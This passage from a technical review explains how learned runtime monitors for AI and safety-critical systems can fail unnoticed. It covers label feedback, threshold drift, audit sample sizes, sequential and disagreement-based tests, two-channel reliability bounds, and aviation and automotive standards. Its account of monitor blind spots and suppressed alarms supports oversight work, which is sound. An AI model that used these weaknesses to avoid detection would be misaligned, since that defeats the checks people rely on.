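Updating is only as reliable as the labels. When Jadhav and colleagues reversed a random 20% of the outcomes, the AUROC fell by 0.006 to 0.038 in simulation and by 0.036 on the real arms. Delivering every outcome five runs late had little effect in simulation but lowered the AUROC by 0.021 on the real arms. Withholding half of the outcomes lowered it by 0.060 on the real arms. These losses are smaller than the gain of about 0.12 from updating. But random mistakes partly cancel out, and the mistakes produced by the feedback described above do not, because they are all in the same direction.

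The main tests avoided this feedback because alarms never stopped a run. In a further simulation, the team stopped half of the runs that raised an alarm and withheld their outcomes, which changed the AUROC by at most 0.019. The other half continued and still supplied labels. Letting half of the flagged runs continue in order to collect data might be acceptable for a robot that stacks blocks, but not for dangerous landings.

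A monitor can also come to treat gradual decline as normal. Jadhav and colleagues adjusted their threshold only after successful runs, since an alarm on a failed run isn't false. When they adjusted it after every run instead, the monitor flagged 29% of failures, compared with 94% under the original rule. Adjusting after every run limits correct alarms as well as false ones. If the target is alarms on 10% of all runs and 40% of runs fail, the threshold rises until the monitor can flag at most a quarter of the failures. Even under the original rule, the false alarm rate rose to between 19% and 37%, well above the 10% target, when light and objects changed together and failures became common.

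Monitors without failure labels are more vulnerable to slow change. Suppose a camera loses 1% of its remaining sharpness every week, and a monitor raises an alarm when sharpness is more than 5% below normal. If "normal" stays fixed, the monitor raises an alarm in the sixth week. If developers reset "normal" every week to the previous week's average, the monitor never raises an alarm, although the camera has lost about 41% of its sharpness after a year.

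Keeping the original monitor or its reference data for comparison makes such a decline visible. *High Time for Pathology AI* recommends finding the cause of a change before retraining, and requires each update to have an approver, a record of what changed and a plan for returning to the previous version. If the cause is a dirty lens, for example, the lens needs cleaning, and retraining the monitor to accept the resulting images would stop it from alerting anyone to the problem.

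## Monitoring the monitor

If a learned monitor can fail without anyone noticing, something should check it, and the same argument applies to the checker. Rabanser, Kapoor and colleagues (2026) point out in *Towards a Science of AI Agent Reliability* that this regress arises when AI agents supervise other agents, because the supervisors have the same limitations as the agents they watch.

Rabanser and colleagues ran 15 models five times on each task, and agents that had solved a task often failed at it on another attempt. An agent working as a monitor might similarly approve an action once and reject the same action later. The regress also appears on a small scale in the study itself, where a language model judged whether the agents had broken safety rules. The researchers list that judge's reliability among the study's limitations.

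For *An investigation of challenges encountered when specifying training data and runtime monitors*, Heyn, Knauss and colleagues (2023) interviewed ten practitioners who work on critical systems. Safety standards fit learned models badly, so companies often base their safety case on a monitor that isn't learned. One developer of perception systems objected that "the safety is now moved from the model to the monitor instead", when it should come from both together. If the monitor is also learned, engineers still have to show that a learned model is safe.

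The regress of monitors checking monitors matters less if each check uses a different kind of evidence from the check below it. A second network that reads the same camera images may well repeat the first network's mistakes, while a check based on true labels or a mathematical proof is less likely to repeat them.

### Auditing the non-alarms

Every missed violation is, by definition, among the inputs on which the monitor raised no alarm. In an audit, people or some other trusted source examine a random sample of these non-alarms and label each as a violation or not. Suppose they check n non-alarms and find no violations. If a share q of all non-alarms were violations, the chance of this result would be (1 − q)ⁿ. Setting that to 0.05 gives the upper limit on q at 95% confidence:

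q = 1 − 0.05^(1/n) ≈ 3/n

After 300 checks without a violation, q is therefore at most about 1%. This sounds cheap, but q is the share of non-alarms that are violations, while developers need the miss rate, which is the share of violations without an alarm. The two are related as follows:

miss rate = q × (share of inputs without an alarm) / base rate

Suppose the monitor raises alarms on 5% of inputs and one input in 1,000 is a violation. With q at 1%, the formula gives an upper limit of 950% on the miss rate, so the 300 checks don't constrain it. To show that the monitor misses at most 10% of violations, the auditors would have to check about 28,500 non-alarms and find no violations. At two minutes each, that is 950 hours of work. They would need 2,850 checks if the base rate were one in 100, and 285,000 if it were one in 10,000.

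A good monitor can still fail this audit. If its true miss rate is 5%, half the permitted level, a sample of 28,500 non-alarms contains 1.5 missed violations on average, so the chance of finding none is about 22%. An audit that allows one missed violation needs about 45,000 checks.

Testing the monitor on known violations requires only a few dozen of them, but finding them can take a lot of work. If the monitor catches 29 out of 29, its miss rate is below 10% at 95% confidence, because a monitor that missed 10% of violations would catch all 29 with probability 0.9²⁹, just under 0.05. When one input in 1,000 is a violation, someone has to examine about 29,000 inputs to find 29 violations. A simulator can produce them faster, but the result then applies only to violations like the simulated ones.

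Auditors can also sample more heavily from inputs that scored just below the alarm threshold, then weight the results to correct for the uneven sampling. This will probably help them find ordinary misses sooner. It helps much less with violations that the monitor rates as perfectly safe, which are the kind that a shared blind spot tends to produce.

The audit's reliability depends on the accuracy of its labels. If the auditors recognise only 80% of the violations they examine, the limit on q rises from 3/n to 3.75/n. The correction is harder to estimate when the policy is vague and people disagree about what counts as a violation.

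Littlewood and Rushby (2012), in *Reasoning About The Reliability Of Diverse Two-Channel Systems*, consider random testing feasible for failure probabilities down to about one in 10,000, provided that test cases occur as often as they do in real operation and testers can tell whether each result is correct. By the 3/n rule, showing a probability that low takes about 30,000 tests without a failure. Showing that a system meets aviation's target of one catastrophic failure per billion flight hours would take three billion flight hours without one. A fleet of 100 aircraft flies about 10 million hours in 33 years, so the test would need as many hours as 300 such fleets fly in that time.

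### Combining true and predicted labels

An audit's result applies only to the period its sample came from. Developers could repeat the audit every week, but if each audit had a 5% chance of wrongly finding a problem, a false alarm would be almost certain eventually. A sequential test avoids this by limiting the chance of any false alarm across all its checks. *Prediction-Powered Risk Monitoring of Deployed Models for Detecting Harmful Distribution Shifts* (Zhang, Cai and colleagues, 2026) develops a sequential test that makes better use of a small number of true labels.

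At each time step, the test receives a few labelled inputs and a larger number of unlabelled ones. A second model predicts labels for all of them. The program then estimates the primary model's current error rate:

estimate = η × U + L − η × P

U is the error rate on the unlabelled inputs according to the predicted labels. L and P are both error rates on the labelled inputs, with L calculated from the true labels and P from the predicted labels. The number η determines how much the estimate relies on predictions. Suppose η is 1, U is 12%, L is 14% and P is 10%. On the labelled inputs, the predicted labels understated the error rate by 4 percentage points, so the program adds 4 points to the 12% and gets 16%.

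This correction keeps the estimate right on average no matter how poor the predicted labels are, although poor labels make it noisier. The program sets η from recent data according to how closely the predicted errors follow the true ones. If the two are unrelated, η should be close to 0, and the estimate depends almost entirely on the true labels.

The program averages these estimates over the whole period since deployment and calculates a lower bound on the true average. It raises an alarm if this lower bound exceeds an upper bound on the error rate before deployment by more than a set tolerance. The probability that it ever raises a false alarm is below a limit the developers choose. Zhang and colleagues set this limit at a fairly high 25% in most of their experiments.

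Each time step in the experiments supplied one labelled input and 15 unlabelled ones. In one experiment, gradually increasing noise degraded the photographs given to an image classifier, and the classifier's average error rate passed the permitted level at step 600. The test raised an alarm at about step 760, compared with step 800 for a test that used only the true labels. A third test, which used no true labels, raised no alarm during the experiment.

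In another experiment, a small language model began to receive questions that were too hard for it. Its average error rate passed the permitted level at step 280, and the alarms came at about step 500 with predicted labels and step 530 without them. Predicted labels shortened the delay by 12%, compared with 20% in the first experiment. Better labelling models led to earlier alarms, with the average alarm at step 509 for the weakest model and step 450 for GPT-4.1.

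Averaging over the whole deployment makes the test slow to detect a late failure. Suppose the error rate starts at 5%, the tolerance is 5 percentage points, and the error rate then jumps to 25%. The average passes 10% within 34 steps of the jump if the jump comes after 100 steps, but takes more than 3,300 steps if it comes after 10,000.

Zhang and colleagues tested primary models, so applying their method to a monitor is an inference, but a fairly direct one, because a monitor is also a model whose answers can be right or wrong. The test would count missed violations instead of the primary model's errors, and a slower, more accurate monitor could predict the labels. Nobody would have to trust this second monitor, because the limit on false alarms would hold even if it had the same blind spots as the first, although the test would then take longer to detect a problem. The chain of monitors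 checking monitors would end at the true labels, provided they came from a random sample of current inputs and not only from cases that had triggered an alarm.

Rare violations remain the main obstacle. If one in 1,000 cases is a violation and the monitor misses 10% of violations, one random label per step would reveal a missed violation about once every 10,000 steps. The guarantee also covers only false alarms, so a long period without an alarm is weak evidence that the monitor still works.

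### Disagreement between models

Sometimes true labels arrive too late or not at all. For such cases, *Reliably detecting model failures in deployment without labels* (Nguyen, Shui and colleagues, 2025) proposes D3M, a test that measures how much a model's predictions could vary without contradicting what it learned in training. The plausible alternative predictions for a batch of inputs should mostly agree if the training data largely determines the answers, but can differ widely if it doesn't.

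Developers train the model with a last layer that produces a range of plausible outputs for each input. They take a batch of familiar inputs and draw many alternative sets of predictions from these ranges. For each set, they calculate the share of inputs on which it disagrees with the model's usual predictions, and record the highest share. If the set that disagrees most does so on 3 of 20 inputs, for example, the result is 15%. They repeat this for many familiar batches to learn which results are normal. In use, the program does the same calculation for each new batch and raises an alarm if the result is higher than those of, say, 90% of the familiar batches.

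Nguyen and colleagues tested D3M on three datasets in which a change in the data was known to make the model worse. They set the false alarm rate on familiar data at no more than 10%. The table gives the share of tests in which D3M detected the change:

| Change | 10 inputs | 20 inputs | 50 inputs |
|---|---|---|---|
| Heart disease records from other hospitals | 38% | 25% | 69% |
| A new collection of everyday photographs | 40% | 45% | 74% |
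| Tissue images from other hospitals | 89% | 93% | 99% |

The heart disease results varied greatly between runs, which may be why 20 inputs did worse than 10. An older method, Detectron, did better in six of the nine comparisons, but it needs the original training data and must retrain models during use. In a separate test on hospital records, D3M monitored a model that predicted which patients would die within 14 days. The model's performance hardly changed over several years, and D3M raised few alarms.

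D3M's theory assumes that the correct answer for any given input stays the same, so D3M would not detect a change like the new definition of sepsis. The model must also be accurate on familiar data. If the alternatives can disagree with it as much on familiar inputs as on new ones, D3M detects harmful changes hardly more often than it raises false alarms, however large the batch is.

The weakest step is the link between disagreement and failure. Nguyen and colleagues prove that more disagreement implies a higher error rate if the disagreement rate rises by at least 2(κ + ε). Here κ is the largest change in the probability of any set of inputs, and ε is an upper bound on the models' error on familiar data. But the inputs on which two models disagree are one such set, so the disagreement rate can rise by at most κ, and no real shift can meet the condition. The underlying difficulty is that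 when two models disagree, at least one is wrong, but without labels there is no way to tell which. The case for D3M therefore depends on the experiments.

These experiments also involved primary models, and extending their results to monitors is harder to justify than it was for the sequential test. Retraining the primary model can change a monitor's correct answer for the same image, which violates D3M's first requirement. If the monitor takes only the images as input, D3M would not detect the change.

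The alternatives also differ only in the last layer, so they all use the same internal features. If those features don't separate safe cases from dangerous ones, the alternatives may all give the same wrong answer. Violations may also be too rare to appear in most batches. When one input in 1,000 is a violation, about 95% of batches of 50 contain none. D3M might give a useful warning that a monitor's inputs have become unfamiliar, but it can't measure how many violations the monitor misses.

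### A last layer that may be perfect

The regress could also end at a component so simple that engineers can make a credible case that it never fails. Littlewood and Rushby analysed this idea after one of them had helped to assess the protection system of Sizewell B, a British nuclear power station. Either of the system's two channels can shut down the reactor. The primary channel runs about 100,000 lines of code, and nobody thought it plausible to claim that the code had no faults. That channel was allowed to fail on at most one in 1,000 occasions when the reactor had to shut down. The secondary channel is hard-wired and much simpler.

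Call the complex channel A and the simple one B. Let p_A be the probability that A fails on a random demand, and p_B the probability that B is imperfect, meaning that there is at least one demand on which it would fail. Then

P(both fail) ≤ P(A fails and B is imperfect) = p_A × p_B

The inequality holds because a perfect B never fails, so both channels can fail only if B is imperfect. Littlewood and Rushby then assume the worst case, in which an imperfect B fails whenever A does. They can multiply the two probabilities because whether B contains a fault doesn't change from one demand to the next, so a failure of A on one demand is no evidence about whether B has one.

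This multiplication isn't valid for two ordinary channels, because difficult inputs can make both fail together, as glare did in the earlier example of a pedestrian detector and its monitor. If A fails on one demand in 1,000 and B on one in 100, both might fail on as many as one in 1,000. But if B has a 1% chance of containing any fault, the probability that both fail is at most 0.001 × 0.01, or one in 100,000.

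The engineers who assess the system don't know p_A and p_B exactly, and their estimates may be linked. If A fails in testing, for instance, they might suspect that the developers of both channels misunderstood the requirements. Littlewood and Rushby therefore add a probability C for causes that could defeat both channels, such as a wrong requirement or a shared sensor:

P(both fail) ≤ C + p_A × p_B

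They suggest one in 100,000 as a cautious value for C, which brings the example's total to two in 100,000. Reducing both p_A and p_B to one in 10,000 would make their product 1,000 times smaller, but the total would fall by only about half, because C stays the same.

A common cause can defeat a working monitor. In 2005, an Airbus A340 flying from Hong Kong to London lost power in two engines because the tanks that fed them were empty, although other tanks held plenty of fuel. Two computers controlled the fuel pumps, and the system had selected the one it rated healthier. That computer gave the right commands, but a fault prevented them from reaching the pumps. A separate device measured the fuel levels and could generate a low-fuel warning, but the aircraft's warning computer ignored it unless both fuel computers had failed. Littlewood and Rushby think the designers probably wanted to avoid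 false alarms. They classify the incident as essentially a common-cause failure, because the fuel control and the warning both relied on the same mistaken idea of a healthy computer.

They therefore recommend that monitors check properties of the whole system, such as whether each tank holds enough fuel, instead of whether each component follows its own requirements. Verifying the monitor alone is not enough if another component can suppress its alarm.

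### Why a learned monitor does not qualify

A single failure in final testing disproves the claim that a channel is perfect. Littlewood and Rushby conclude that the developers must then replace the whole channel. The learned monitors described so far missed violations in tests unless they rejected everything or were tested on very few cases. For a monitor with known misses, p_B is 1, so the bound is p_A, the same as with no monitor, even though the monitor may still prevent many accidents.

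In *What, Indeed, is an Achievable Provable Guarantee for Learning-Enabled Safety Critical Systems*, Bensalem, Cheng and colleagues (2023) doubt that a perfect or possibly perfect machine learning model exists for any real application, because failures are too easy to find. Learned models usually lack a precise specification to verify them against. Verification methods already struggle with ordinary programs of several thousand lines, and modern networks have millions or billions of neurons.

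A smaller monitor would not necessarily solve the problem. The runway monitor by Valentin and colleagues applies one short formula to 34 patterns, and an engineer could easily prove that activating another pattern never lowers its score. But the patterns come from a large network, and the proof would not show that these patterns become active whenever a runway appears.

The two-channel result suggests that a learned monitor is better placed inside channel A, together with the primary model. Suppose the primary model makes a dangerous error on one demand in 100, and the learned monitor misses 30% of these errors. Channel A then fails on 0.3% of demands. If channel B is a simple verified rule with a 1% chance of being imperfect and C is one in 100,000, the probability that both channels fail is at most 0.003 × 0.01 + 0.00001, or four in 100,000.

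The learned monitor reduces p_A, and testing it together with the primary model accounts for any tendency of the two to fail on the same inputs. Testing them together also fits the developer's view that safety should come from the combination of the two. Terrosi and colleagues concluded that developers would have to repeat the test whenever they retrained the primary model.

Channel B can protect only against dangers that a simple rule can describe, such as an obstacle within braking distance. Most policies for language models cannot be written as such a rule. Rabanser and colleagues suggest enclosing an AI agent in small verified components that enforce narrow limits, for example by preventing it from deleting files outside its working directory. The agent could still do harm within those limits.

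Even a rule that has been proven correct can fail if its inputs are wrong. In 2008, an Airbus A330 had an accident near Learmonth, Australia, because an algorithm failed to filter out false spikes in sensor data. Littlewood and Rushby cite the case as a reminder that sensor processing can be a single point of failure in a system with otherwise diverse channels.

### What standards require

Aviation guidelines already recommend pairing a complex function with a monitor. Littlewood and Rushby also describe a position paper by certification experts from Europe and the Americas, who worried that no amount of care in development could justify enough confidence in a single complex program. The experts recommended fault tolerance through diverse, redundant or simple designs. Littlewood and Rushby propose formally verifying the monitor or generating it automatically from a formal requirement. With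 either method, the requirement itself could still be wrong.

Car makers have less numerical guidance. According to an engineer interviewed by Heyn and colleagues, ISO 26262, the main functional safety standard for road vehicles, sets acceptable failure rates for hardware but not for software. A developer who measured a learned monitor's miss rate would therefore have no figure in the standard to compare it with. A safety manager in the same study said that when a safety-rated component shares a system with an unrated one, the designers must prevent interference between them, for example by protecting the memory. In such a design, only the monitor has the safety rating, so a learned monitor would have to earn a rating that the primary model could not.

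EASA's (2024) aviation guidance covers the in-flight monitoring described earlier and also systems that make decisions automatically under human oversight, where a person oversees the automatic checks. A pilot on final approach has far less time to reject a bad decision than a programmer has to reject a bad suggestion from an AI coding assistant. Rabanser and colleagues argue that human review allowed these assistants to spread despite their errors, because programmers can reject bad suggestions before they take effect.
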